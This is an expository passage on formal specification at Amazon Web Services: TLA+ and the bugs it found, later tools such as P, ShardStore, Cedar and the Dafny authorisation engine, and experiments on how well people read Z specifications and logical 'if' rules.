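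## TLA+ at Amazon Web Services, 2011 to 2015

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out storage and computing power, software engineers wrote formal specifications themselves, mostly for systems they worked on. On the railways, specialists usually wrote the specifications, and signalling engineers reviewed the rules or judged the results. The AWS engineers started in 2011 and settled on TLA+, a language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport created in the 1990s. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes the first three years. A lightly edited version appeared in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in April 2015 as *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*.

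The engineers worried about rare coincidences. S3, Amazon's Simple Storage Service, was handling 1.1 million requests per second, so an error that occurs once in a billion requests would happen about every 15 minutes. AWS already used design reviews, code reviews and stress tests, but these missed some errors in which the code correctly implemented a flawed design.

### A small replication protocol in TLA+

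A TLA+ specification describes a system's state with variables, gives their starting values and lists the steps that may change them. In an invented example, a storage service keeps a customer's file on two servers, A and B, so that the file survives if A's disk fails. Three true-or-false variables are enough: "onA" and "onB" record which servers have the file, and "confirmed" records whether the service has told the customer that the file is safe. All three start as false. There are four possible steps:

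| Step | Allowed when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | A does not have the file, and the service has not confirmed it | onA becomes true |
| Copy | Exactly one server has the file | onA and onB are both true |
| Confirm | A has the file, and the service has not confirmed it | confirmed becomes true |
| Disk failure | A has the file | onA becomes false |

These steps resemble the events of Event-B, each with a guard and an action. TLA+ writes a step as a formula about two successive states, using a prime (′) for values in the later one. The formula for Confirm is:

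onA ∧ ¬confirmed ∧ (confirmed′ = TRUE) ∧ (onA′ = onA) ∧ (onB′ = onB)

Under the last two clauses, confirming a file does not change where it is. Without them, onA and onB could take any value. The full specification joins the four steps with "or", so when several steps are possible, any of them may come next.

Many engineers prefer to write in PlusCal, a language that looks more like ordinary code. A tool then translates it into TLA+. In PlusCal, Confirm is roughly "await onA ∧ ¬confirmed; confirmed := TRUE". Programmers will recognise the assignment, and they don't have to list the variables that stay the same.

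The service should never lose a file that it has confirmed. As an invariant, this is:

confirmed ⇒ (onA ∨ onB)

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, begins at the starting state and finds every state that one step can reach, then every state reachable from those, until no new ones appear. Three true-or-false variables have eight combinations, and this protocol can reach all eight. One of them violates the invariant, and TLC would report how the system got there:

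| Step taken | onA | onB | confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | false | false | false |
| Receive | true | false | false |
| Confirm | true | false | true |
| Disk failure | false | false | true |

The service confirmed the file before making a second copy. If the engineers allow Confirm only when both servers have the file, the protocol can reach six states, and the invariant holds in all of them.

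This result depends on what the engineers put into the model. The model has no step in which B's disk fails. If they added one, TLC would find a trace in which both disks fail before the service can make a new copy. No protocol that uses only two servers can prevent that, so the engineers would have to decide how close together they expect failures to be.

The invariant is a safety property, which rules out bad states, so it also holds for a service that never confirms anything. To specify that the service eventually confirms each file, the engineers would need a liveness property, which requires that something happen.

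Real specifications often allow unlimited numbers of files or messages, so engineers give TLC a finite version to search. MIT's *Notes for 6.826 lecture 2*, from a course that teaches the Amazon paper, say that such a search is less conclusive than a proof but takes much less work, and that most bugs show up in small examples.

### What the engineers found

By 2014, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Lamport, in *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper*, notes that the number of systems had reached 14 by the time the article was in print. Newcombe and colleagues give details of six components, with line counts that exclude comments:

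| Service | Component | Length of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Low-level network algorithm | 804 lines of PlusCal | Two bugs, then more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 lines of PlusCal | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 lines of TLA+ | Three bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 lines of PlusCal | Three bugs |
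| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 lines of PlusCal | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines of TLA+ | One bug, and verified an aggressive optimisation |

That makes ten bugs in the original designs, in about 3,000 lines of specification. The shortest specification exposed as many bugs as the longest.

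Tim Rath created DynamoDB's replication and fault-tolerance mechanisms and tested them heavily on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He also wrote detailed informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and specified the mechanisms in a couple of weeks. Running on a cluster of ten machines, TLC found a bug that could lose customers' data if a particular sequence of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest trace that showed the bug had 35 steps.

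A person would have had little chance of finding that trace by reading the specification. If only two steps were possible at each point, there would be about 34 billion sequences of 35 steps. TLC can cover so many because different sequences often lead to the same state, which it needs to explore only once. Newcombe and colleagues say the bug had passed extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing. They give the length of the shortest trace only for this bug. In their 2014 table, they write that some of DynamoDB's three bugs needed 35 steps, while Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) write "up to 35" in theirs.

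The team appears to have already known about the S3 bug in the redistribution of data. Bogdan Munteanu, another of the paper's authors, chose an algorithm with a known bug for his first specification. Reviewers had missed the bug, and it had surfaced only after months of testing. Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but TLC showed that the same problem could still occur in a different way. A stronger fix then passed TLC's checks.

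TLC didn't find the liveness bug in the lock manager's lock-free data structure because the engineers had not used it to check any liveness properties.

### Presenting TLA+ as testable pseudocode

Chris Newcombe, who brought TLA+ to AWS, had first tried another specification language, Alloy, but found no practical way to describe complex data structures in it. He then had trouble interesting his colleagues in TLA+, because they had almost no spare time. After the success with DynamoDB, he and Rath presented TLA+ to other engineers in a talk called "Debugging Designs". They described it as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". They also didn't explain that TLA stands for "Temporal Logic of Actions", because the full name would make the language seem more complicated than it was.

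The paper contains no excerpts from specifications, because Newcombe and colleagues thought the unfamiliar syntax could put off new users. Those users were professional programmers, who are better prepared than most people to read a formal language. If the notation could discourage them, a formula is unlikely to be easy to read for someone without that background.

According to Newcombe and colleagues, engineers from entry level to one of the most senior grades learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their evenings and weekends without help. The TCAS II reviewers had only a ten-minute tutorial, but they just had to read tables, while the AWS engineers had to write specifications. Fan Zhang, who specified the S3 network algorithm in a couple of weeks, worked faster in PlusCal than in TLA+. She then helped other S3 engineers write their first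 specifications, although she was still fairly new to the language.

Marc Brooker, who found TLA+ through the talk and used it on EBS, later wrote about the effort of learning it in *Getting into formal specification, and getting my team into it too*. He says he still dislikes the syntax, though he calls it "nice to read". He found it surprisingly hard at first because the printed manuals used mathematical symbols such as ∃, while he had to type something different.

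Other companies have found TLA+ harder to adopt. In *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice*, Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer (2024) analysed 16 papers on industrial use. The two main problems they identified were the steep learning curve and the difficulty of deciding what to include in a model. Some of the papers recommended PlusCal because engineers with little training in formal methods could read it.

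### Performance problems and the gap between design and code

TLA+ did not help AWS predict when a service would become unusably slow. In an example from Newcombe and colleagues, a server pauses briefly, perhaps to free memory, and the programs waiting for it give up and send their requests again. The extra requests slow the server further, so more programs give up and retry. The service is still following its design and will eventually get through the work, but customers can't use it in the meantime.

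An engineer could specify a maximum response time in TLA+, but the disks, operating systems and networks that AWS used did not guarantee response times, so the real system could not always have met that limit. AWS accepted short delays but not long ones, and its engineers knew of no feasible way to model the difference.

TLA+ is also unsuited to statements about how often something happens. According to an introduction on the Microsoft Research website, TLA+ can only state that a property is true of every possible run, so it cannot express a requirement that 99% of runs end correctly. Brooker (2022) was still hoping for tools that could check a design and also answer questions about its performance.

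Engineers most often asked how they could know that the code matched the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answer that they could not. On Paris metro line 14, a chain of proofs connected the specification to the program, but AWS had nothing similar for systems as large as its own. Programmers could therefore introduce a bug that the design did not contain, or change the code later without updating the specification. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) review this work in their talk *TLA+ at AWS* and list keeping models and code consistent among TLA+'s weaknesses. AWS has since added other languages, some closer to ordinary code.

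### How the engineers checked their designs

Newcombe and colleagues say that engineers usually design for the case where everything works, then try to imagine what could go wrong. They almost always stop before reaching the rarest combinations of events, because there are too many to imagine. With TLA+, the engineers at Amazon first wrote down what must always be true, then listed the events the system had to survive, such as network errors, crashes, data centre failures and operator mistakes. The model checker TLC tried these events in every combination and order. The engineers still had to think of each event, but no longer had to imagine how the events might interact.

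When TLC found a violation, the engineers read the trace. In a comment on *Challenges in Designing at Scale*, a blog post by the AWS executive James Hamilton, Rath wrote that the traces made the problems "very clear, and easy to understand". He doubted that he would have found the bugs without the tool, however long he thought. Most of the Bosch engineers surveyed in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* found inconsistent specifications hard to identify and understand, even though most of them used tools such as model checkers. Rath had the advantage of reading about a system he had designed, in terms he had chosen.

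Some of the benefits came before anyone ran the model checker. AWS engineers wrote designs in English, then gradually rewrote parts of them in PlusCal or TLA+, and often learned something important in the process. Munteanu's second specification revealed several important ambiguities in the algorithm's documentation, but no bugs in the algorithm. Newcombe specified a replication system that another engineer had designed, and understood it well enough afterward to propose a change that greatly reduced the delay when writing data.

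Someone who receives a finished specification misses this benefit, and that matters more now that programs can write specifications. *Specula* (2026) presents a tool that generates TLA+ specifications of existing software and has found 249 bugs, but its users do not have to work out the design themselves as Newcombe did.

### How far the results can be trusted

The six people who wrote the Amazon paper had all used TLA+ successfully and wanted others to adopt it. Lamport, in *Industrial Use of TLA⁺*, quotes Newcombe as calling TLA+ "the most valuable thing that I've learned in my professional career". The paper reports significant benefits on all ten systems and does not mention anyone who tried TLA+ and gave up. Outsiders cannot check the specifications, because companies almost always keep them private.

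Amazon also had no control group that spent the same weeks on another round of review or testing instead of TLA+. Newcombe and colleagues are sure they would not have found some of the bugs any other way. The DynamoDB bug supports this, since it had already survived so much checking. But testing did eventually find the bug that Munteanu started with, so the main advantages of TLA+ in that case were speed and catching the faulty fix.

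Michael Deardeuff and Newcombe independently specified the same important algorithm, in quite different styles, and found the same critical bug. This was the closest thing to a repeated experiment. The paper concludes that the benefits do not depend much on the engineer. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one algorithm and two engineers who were enthusiastic about the method.

The people who learned TLA+ were mostly volunteers with a difficult problem. Brooker recalls that it appealed most to colleagues who, like him, thought correct software was possible but did not trust themselves to write it unaided. Others thought the goal was unrealistic, or had not yet had enough trouble with bugs to want help. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche describe engineers learning the language in less than a week, and add "survival bias?" in brackets. The figure of two to three weeks is good evidence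 of how quickly motivated programmers can learn TLA+, but weak evidence of how long an average engineer would need, and weaker still for a pilot.

The success stories have also influenced one another. Seven of the 16 papers that Bögli and colleagues reviewed cite the Amazon paper, and one names it as a key reason for trying TLA+. Bögli and colleagues warn that companies rarely publish papers about methods that failed.

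Engineers may also have picked designs they already suspected had bugs. This objection applies less to a report from Microsoft, quoted by Lamport, in which a team specified a data structure only to practise PlusCal. The team had designed it carefully, reviewed the code thoroughly and stress-tested it for days, and they were very confident in it, but TLC still found a safety violation.

### Reading specifications written by others

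Newcombe and colleagues recommend specifications as documentation for new team members. A specification is shorter than the code and more precise than English, and newcomers can experiment with it. But the paper contains no example of a newcomer who learned a system this way, or of an engineer who found a mistake by reading a colleague's specification. Before adopting TLA+, the engineers did read another company's specification of a processor-memory protocol, but to find out whether the language could handle real systems, not to check the protocol.

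Reports from other companies add little. In his collection, Lamport reports that Microsoft gives Cosmos DB customers TLA+ specifications of the database's guarantees, but he does not say whether customers understand them. At Intel, a team of verification specialists used TLA+ on a new processor design. A design lead praised them for finding "hundreds of bugs", but he was judging their results and may never have read the specifications.

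The best evidence from AWS is more recent and consists of a few anecdotes. *Beyond the Code* (2023), a blog post by someone who taught a ten-week TLA+ course there, describes an engineer new to the language who started from a protocol model the teacher had written. Within a couple of days, he was writing his own variants and using them to solve his problem. He must have understood the original fairly well to do this, though he too could use the model checker to find out when a variant failed.

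The same teacher showed a class a model of two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to save a change. In the model, each participant could read the others' states directly. The engineers asked why it did not use messages, as a real system would. This was a useful validation question, because a model without messages cannot show what happens when one is lost. The teacher explained that the simpler version was enough to study how the protocol gets stuck when its coordinator fails, then wrote a version with messages for the next class. It was longer but showed no interesting new behaviour. The engineers had used their knowledge of distributed systems to spot a real simplification in someone else's specification, but they needed its author to tell them whether the simplification mattered.

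## Amazon's later specification languages and their readers

By 2023, AWS's code repositories held more than 100 TLA+ models, but Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche still described the language's use as sporadic. An engineer with a hard problem would learn TLA+, write a model, fix the design and move on. Marc Brooker, one of the company's early TLA+ enthusiasts, and Ankush Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025) that many engineers struggled to become productive in TLA+ when AWS tried to spread formal methods beyond the first teams. They think this was because TLA+ looks more like mathematics than like the programming languages most developers know, although they also consider its closeness to mathematics a strength.

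AWS kept TLA+ and added specification languages that look more like ordinary code. It also built products that use formal logic but show customers only the results. Almost all the evidence about these tools comes from AWS employees, who chose which results to publish.

### P and communicating state machines

P began at Microsoft, where a team used it to design the USB 3.0 drivers for Windows 8, according to P's *Case Studies*. AWS has developed it since 2019. In P, an engineer describes a system as several state machines that send each other messages. In P's *Client Server* tutorial, a client asks a bank's server for a withdrawal, and a separate database holds the balances. Brooker and Desai say that Amazon's developers already think about systems this way, because most of them build services that exchange messages. The TCAS II group had made a similar choice when it described collision avoidance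 through the states of nearby aircraft, which pilots already thought about.

A P model describes how a design works, while a P specification states what must hold whatever happens. P's *Lock Server* describes a server that gives programs exclusive use of a shared resource, such as a file. The main requirement is that only one client at a time may hold the lock. In P, the specification is another small state machine, which watches the messages and keeps its own record. In an invented run, it might work like this:

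| Message | Holder on record before the message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server grants the lock to client 1 | Nobody | Allowed |
| Server refuses client 2 | Client 1 | Allowed |
| Client 1 releases the lock | Client 1 | Allowed |
| Server grants the lock to client 2 | Nobody | Allowed |
| Server grants the lock to client 3 | Client 2 | Violation |

For two clients, the same requirement in linear temporal logic is G ¬(holds1 ∧ holds2). The formula is shorter, but it doesn't specify how to tell which client holds the lock. The state machine determines this from the messages, in steps a programmer can follow. A server that refuses every client would satisfy both versions, so P's documentation advises engineers to add a liveness property.

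P's checker tries many orders of messages and failures, and gives the engineer a trace when the specification fails. It favours the orders most likely to expose errors, so a run that finds none is not a proof of correctness, according to P's documentation. The project has since added other analysis tools, including a verifier.

Desai, Brooker and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems*, say that engineers eliminated a large fraction of the bugs while still writing the specifications. They consider P's resemblance to a programming language one of the main reasons for its wide use. Neither they nor Brooker and Desai compare P and TLA+ on how quickly engineers learn them or how well engineers understand a colleague's specification.

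### Checking production logs

Like the first TLA+ users, service teams kept asking how a checked design related to the code they shipped. In 2023 AWS built PObserve, which checks the logs of a running service against its P specification. According to P's documentation, engineers write a parser that turns log lines into timestamped events. PObserve sorts the events from all the machines into one sequence and passes them to the specification's state machines.

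P's documentation demonstrates this on the lock server. One log of 10,000 events passes, and another produces the message "Lock 0 is already acquired, expects lock error but received lock success", along with the line of the specification that failed. An engineer who has never read the specification could understand this message and look for the fault.

Log checking narrows the gap between design and code, but it covers only the runs the service has logged. It also depends on the parser and the clocks. If one machine's clock runs slow, a legitimate grant could appear to come before the release that made it possible, and PObserve would report a violation that never happened.

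### The change to S3's consistency

AWS used P for a major change to its storage service, S3. Until December 2020, a customer who saved a new version of a file and immediately read it back would, in rare cases, get the old version. This happened because a cache, a fast copy of the records about each file, could fall behind. *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's Werner Vogels, describes the solution, a new component called a witness that is notified of every change to a file. Before the cache answers a request, it checks with the witness whether its copy is out of date.

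The requirement is that a read that starts after a write has finished must return that write or a later one. The design is much harder to judge than this requirement, because many customers may read, write and delete the same file while machines fail. The S3 team made P models of all the core protocols involved. It also used proofs, tests and model checking of the code itself, and according to All Things Distributed, this took more work than writing the code.

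Brooker and Desai report that P removed "several" design bugs from this project but give no number. The only count in P's *Case Studies* is for a smaller system that sends software updates to devices over the internet. The team found three bugs in that system's model that pointed to possible faults in the real software.

### ShardStore and specifications in the programmers' own language

For ShardStore, the software that stores S3's data on individual disks, AWS went further and wrote its specifications in Rust, the same language as ShardStore itself. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, first wrote models in languages they knew, including Alloy and the language of the model checker SPIN. They switched to Rust after talking to the engineers about who would maintain the models.

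The result is an executable reference model, a much simpler program that should give the same answers as the real one. ShardStore finds data on disk through a complicated structure that allows for slow disks, crashes and the reuse of freed space. The reference model for this structure is an ordinary lookup table in memory, which returns the value stored under a name until someone replaces or deletes it. The reference models take up 450 lines, compared with about 44,000 for the implementation.

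A testing tool generates random sequences of operations, runs them on both programs and compares the results. It also checks that any data ShardStore reported as safely stored before a crash is still readable afterwards, unless something newer has replaced it. The team runs tens of millions of sequences before each release.

One ShardStore bug shows that a readable rule can be broken in ways that are hard to predict from the rule. ShardStore marks the start of each block of data with two fixed bytes and puts a random identifier at both ends. In the failing trace, a crash destroyed the end of one block, and ShardStore wrote a new block in the gap. By chance, the missing bytes of the old identifier matched the marker at the start of the new block. The old block therefore looked intact, and when ShardStore later cleaned up that part of the disk, it skipped the new block and lost it.

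The tool also shortens the traces engineers have to read. For another bug, the first failing sequence had 61 operations, including nine crashes, and wrote 226 kilobytes of data. The tool cut the sequence to six operations, with one crash and two bytes of data. The bug was in the reference model, which did not update correctly after a crash.

The checks stopped 16 issues from reaching customers: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving simultaneous operations. Two of the 16 were in the reference models, so even very short specifications in a familiar language contained errors that their authors had missed.

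Bornholt and colleagues also give unusually good evidence about who maintained the specifications. Two formal methods experts worked on the models and tests for nine months, and a third joined them for three. The ShardStore engineers, who had no experience of formal methods, then took over most of the work. By 2021 people other than the experts were the last to have edited 18% of the lines in the tests, and three engineers had each written more than 100 lines. The engineers also used the reference models as stand-ins for real components in their everyday tests, so their own work depended on keeping the models up to date.

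The engineers must have understood at least part of a specification to edit it, but that does not show that they could judge whether it was complete. The models deliberately leave out most disk errors and shortages of space. The team reports only one bug that the checks should have caught but missed, and another engineer found it by reading the code. The checks missed it because all the tests had used such a large cache that they rarely ran the faulty part of the program.

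### Cedar and its models

Cedar, which AWS introduced in 2023, is a language in which application developers write rules about who may do what. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an application for sharing to-do lists. One rule permits users to do anything with a list they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does.

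The rules resemble English, but an error in one can make it misleading. Suppose a developer writes this rule to protect lists that someone has locked:

forbid(principal, action == Action::"DeleteList", resource) when { resource.loked };

The developer has misspelt "locked". Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so this one forbids nothing, and another rule could let people delete locked lists. A reviewer could easily mistake it for a working ban. Cedar's validator can catch the error by comparing each rule with a list of the attributes that exist, but only if the developer runs the validator.

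Cedar itself has a formal specification. The team first wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and later in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. As with ShardStore, the team runs millions of random inputs through both the specification and the production version, which is written in Rust, and compares the answers. It also proves general properties of the Lean model, for example that a matching "forbid" rule always leads to a refusal.

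The Lean model of Cedar's validator has 532 lines, compared with 6,702 in the Rust version. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* calls the models "highly readable" and recommends them as documentation for Cedar's users as well as its developers. The part that decides whether to allow a request is indeed readable, since it is only a few lines long and closely follows the English rule. But according to the same post, Lean has a steep learning curve. The proof about the validator has 4,686 lines and took 18 person-days. Readers can leave the proofs to Lean's checker, but they still need to understand the model and the statement of each theorem.

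Disselkoen and colleagues list the bugs they found and some that their random tests missed:

| Method | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and its proofs | 4 | The validator could run forever |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | The two measured the length of text differently |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 | The formatter deleted some comments |
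| Missed by random testing | 9 | The program crashed on certain malformed rules |

The bug that could make the validator run forever appears in both the top and bottom rows because the random tests missed it and the proof exposed it.

The disagreement about the length of text was a question of requirements. "Café" has four letters, but a computer normally stores it as five bytes, and some symbols that look like one character consist of several. Each program used an exact and reasonable definition of length, and no proof could have shown which one Cedar's users would expect. The team decided that the feature confused people more than it helped, and removed it before release.

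### Replacing the AWS authorisation engine

AWS also used Dafny to replace the engine that decides, more than a billion times per second, whether to allow requests to its services. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe the four-year project in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*. The old engine was written in Java and had no formal specification, so the team wrote one from the code and documentation, then proved that a new, faster program satisfied it.

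The specification left out everything that only made the program faster. For example, its definition of how a pattern such as "photo-*.jpg" matches a name is about ten lines long. The fast version is 220 lines of Dafny, half of which are there only for the proof.

The engineers who ran the old engine knew authorisation well but did not know Dafny. They wanted to review the code before it went into service, but Dafny's standard compiler produced Java that was very hard to read, so the team wrote its own compiler, which produced Java that looked handwritten. Compilation took about a third of the project. Chakarov and colleagues say that the readable code was crucial to winning enough trust to launch, and it let the engineers check the program independently. However, they were reading the implementation, so their approval is not evidence that they could read the specification.

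Testing against the old engine provided a rare count of the errors in a specification that specialists had written with great care. Early random tests found 13 differences. After correcting these and proving 52 general properties of the specification, the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and found seven more mismatches, all because the specification was inaccurate or incomplete.

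One of the seven came from the team's deliberate choice to leave milliseconds out of dates and times. They wanted to keep the specification simple, and reasoned that changes to access rules take seconds to spread around the world anyway. Suppose a rule allows access until 0.5 seconds past noon, and a request arrives 0.7 seconds past noon. The old engine would refuse the request, but an engine that ignores milliseconds would treat the two times as equal and allow it. A reviewer could have fully understood this simplification and agreed with it.

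The final version matched the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, and AWS launched it in 2024. The match is very strong evidence that the specification describes how the old engine behaves on real requests. It does not show that customers want this behaviour, since the new engine would reproduce any bad rule in the old one.

### Showing customers who has access

AWS customers write access rules too, and a large organisation may have so many that nobody can work out their combined effect by reading them. A computer can translate the rules into logic and search all possible requests at once. Cedar's tools, for example, can check whether a new set of rules has the same effect as an old one. A program called a solver looks for a request that one set would allow and the other would refuse. If none exists, the sets are equivalent. If the solver finds one, the customer can look at that request and decide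 which answer is right.

With this comparison, the customer still has to know what to ask. IAM Access Analyzer, which Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche list among the customer features that use automated reasoning, removes much of that work. It examines the rules on a customer's resources and reports who outside the organisation can reach which resource and what they can do with it. For example, it might report that anyone on the internet can read the files in a folder called "payroll". The customer then marks the access as intended or changes the rules.

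The customer never sees a formula or has to imagine possible requests. They only need to know whether outsiders should be able to read the payroll files, which is a question about their own organisation. The railway tools divided the work similarly by showing signalling engineers a violation on a track plan.

The findings help only if the customer reads them carefully, and a customer with hundreds to review may approve a dangerous one out of habit. The findings also cover only access that exists, so they will not show that the customer forgot to give an employee access to something.

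### Rules and requirements drafted by language models

Brooker and Desai expect language models to make formal methods much easier to adopt by helping developers write specifications. The P project already offers such a tool, PeasyAI, which drafts state machines, specifications and tests from a design document and tries to repair its own errors. P's project page says people can stay involved. As with generated TLA+ specifications, engineers who only approve a draft may learn less than if they had written it.

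In two other AWS products, a language model writes a draft for customers to approve. One, Automated Reasoning checks, is a feature of Bedrock, the company's service for building AI applications, and became generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy. A language model extracts variables, each with an English description, and logical rules that connect them. The customer can edit and test these before using them to check a chatbot's answers.

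Suppose the document states that employees who have worked at the company for at least 12 months can take parental leave. A natural translation is:

months ≥ 12 ⇒ eligible

This matches the sentence, but it places no restriction on people who have worked there for less time. The product can generate scenarios that the rules permit and ask the customer whether each one should be possible. For this rule, it might produce an employee who joined three months ago and is eligible. A personnel manager would probably reject that at once, even if they had seen nothing wrong with the formula. If nobody else qualifies for leave, the correct rule is:

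months ≥ 12 ⇔ eligible

The correction affects later checks of the chatbot's answers. A language model translates each question and answer into the same variables, and a solver compares them with the rules. Under the original rule, the solver could not show that an answer promising someone leave after three months contradicted the rules.

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for these checks. This is the company's own figure for how well the product checks answers, not for how often customers notice a wrong or missing rule. A solver can correctly check an answer against a rule that is itself wrong. The team that replaced the authorisation engine was mostly specialists, and they still had to compare it with real requests to find the last seven errors. A personnel manager has no older system to compare the rules with and must rely on the document and their own knowledge of the company.

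Kiro, a coding tool that AWS released as a preview in July 2025, shows developers requirements written in English instead of logic. A developer describes a feature, and a language model drafts the requirements in EARS, a style of structured English that engineers at Rolls-Royce devised. A typical requirement might be "WHEN a customer cancels an order THE SYSTEM SHALL refund the payment". The developer can correct the requirements before Kiro drafts a design, a list of tasks and finally the code.

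EARS sets the order of a sentence's parts but, unlike FRETISH, does not assign each sentence a formula. The refund requirement is easy to read, but it doesn't specify how soon the money must arrive or what happens if the order has already left the warehouse. Henkel and colleagues found that engineers often misread structured English even when each sentence had one exact meaning. With EARS, a developer and the language model can interpret the same sentence differently without either breaking a rule.

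In November 2025 AWS added tests to Kiro that may expose some of these differences. Kiro derives general properties from the requirements and checks them by running the code on many random inputs, much as the ShardStore team did. If a test fails, the developer gets a concrete case to judge. But the test also depends on a language model's interpretation of the requirement. The code and the test may both treat a refund as due only before the order ships, and then the test will pass even if that interpretation is wrong.

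## Experiments on how well people read Z, state machines and linear temporal logic

Few industrial projects recorded how often readers misunderstood a specification. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to measure this in experiments, mainly on Z, state machines and linear temporal logic (LTL). Participants usually read a short specification and answer questions about it, and the researchers count the mistakes.

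### Names and layout in Z

Z is the notation that Abrial and others used to rebuild the SACEM train control code. A Z specification consists of schemas, which are boxes that list variables at the top and logical conditions on those variables below. A question mark after a name marks an input, an exclamation mark an output, and a prime (′) the later value, as in TLA+.

Finney (1998), in *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification*, tested 147 computing students on a 15-line specification for adding a user to a network. In one version, the two lines that change the data were:

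Unused_Ids′ = Unused_Ids \ {n?}

Users′ = Users ∪ {name? ↦ n?}

They remove the number n? from the set of unused identity numbers and pair it with the new user's name. In other versions, Finney replaced the helpful names with "Avids" and "Net".

One of the three questions was which sets show how many users the network can support. The answer is both sets together, because adding a user moves one number from the first set to the second and leaves the total unchanged. The specification doesn't state this explicitly, so the students had to infer it from the operation.

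The average score was only about 1.3 out of 3, but it varied between versions:

| Version | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Helpful names and English comments | 1.71 |
| The same, merged into one schema | 1.74 |
| Helpful names only | 1.32 |
| Comments only | 0.84 |
| Neither | 1.06 |

Only the names had a statistically significant effect on the average score, although students whose specifications had comments were more likely to answer all three questions correctly. Students tended to rate the merged version as less clear than the version with separate schemas, but scored about the same on both.

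Among the first 62 students, 19 got every question wrong and 20 got every question right. Finney concluded that many aspiring software engineers will be unable to read even basic formal specifications, however much training they receive. Her experiment cannot support such a strong claim, because 26 of the 62 students had attended just one three-hour lecture on Z and she did not test anyone again after further training.

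*The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications* (Finney, Fedorec and Fenton, 1997) reports a separate experiment with 65 students who had received about 40 hours of teaching in Z. Each student had an hour to answer 20 questions about a specification of an office telephone directory. Those who read it as a single schema of 110 lines averaged 20.5 marks out of 60, compared with 26.7 for those given six main schemas of about 20 lines each and 27.5 for those given 18 smaller ones. The difference between the last two averages was not significant.

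Breaking up the long schema therefore helped, but the students still averaged less than half marks. Some ran out of time, which lowered the scores on the final questions. Finney also rated the difficulty of each question and found no clear relationship between her ratings and the students' scores. This suggests that experts may be poor judges of what other people find hard to read.

### How trained readers reason about "if"

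Psychologists have long known that people make predictable mistakes when they reason about "if" in everyday language. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested whether people trained in Z make the same mistakes with formal rules. Of their 120 participants, 22 were professionals from software companies and the rest were university staff and students. The participants had used Z for an average of 4.6 years, and 110 of them had studied formal logic.

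One task concerned a program that monitors a nuclear reactor:

coolertemp > Maxtemp ⇒ ¬(reactor_status! = Ok)

If the cooler is above its maximum temperature, the program must not report that the reactor is OK. The researchers told participants that the reported status was not OK and asked what they could conclude about the temperature. The correct answer is "nothing", although it is tempting to conclude that the temperature was above the maximum.

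In an invented example, the maximum is 300 degrees, the cooler is at 250, and the program reports a fault because a pump has failed. The rule only restricts what happens above 300 degrees, so it still holds when the status is not OK and the cooler is not too hot.

For a rule of the form a ⇒ b, the results were:

| What participants knew | Correct conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a is true | b is true | 98% correct |
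| b is false | a is false | 83% correct |
| a is false | Nothing about b | Up to 30% wrongly drew a conclusion |
| b is true | Nothing about a | Up to 45% wrongly drew a conclusion |

The mistake in the last two rows is reading "if" as "exactly when". Reviewers who make this mistake can overlook a missing rule, as in the earlier parental leave example.

Participants scored 90% on rules about realistic systems, such as the reactor, and 79% on rules about colours and shapes. But in the team's other studies, participants often did better on the abstract versions. Familiar names can help readers follow a rule or lead them to answer from general knowledge. Vinter (1998) reports in *Evaluating formal specifications* that people's reasoning also varied with their experience and with the position of "not" in a rule.

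In a pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating one simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that teams could miss such errors in peer review. Adding reviewers helps catch them only if some of the reviewers read the Z differently.

They also built a statistical model to predict which rules people would misread. It adds up numbers for the reader's expertise, the type of inference and how realistic the content is, then converts the total z into a probability of being correct:

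p = e^z / (1 + e^z)

They apply it to this rule about a missile:

current ≠ target ⇒ report = Miss

Someone who knows that the report is "Hit" should conclude that the missile is at its target. For an expert z is 3.08, which gives a 95.6% chance of a correct answer. For a novice who sees single letters instead of names, the chance is about 60%. The researchers then reverse the rule:

report = Hit ⇒ current = target

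This means the same thing if "Hit" and "Miss" are the only possible reports, but readers can now reason forwards. The predicted chances rise to 99.5% for the expert and 97.1% for the novice, who now also benefits from meaningful names.

The advice to write rules in the direction people will use them is sensible, but the model is weak evidence for it. The model classified 88% of the answers correctly, but about 85% of all answers were correct, so predicting success every time would have done almost as well.

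### What Z leaves unstated

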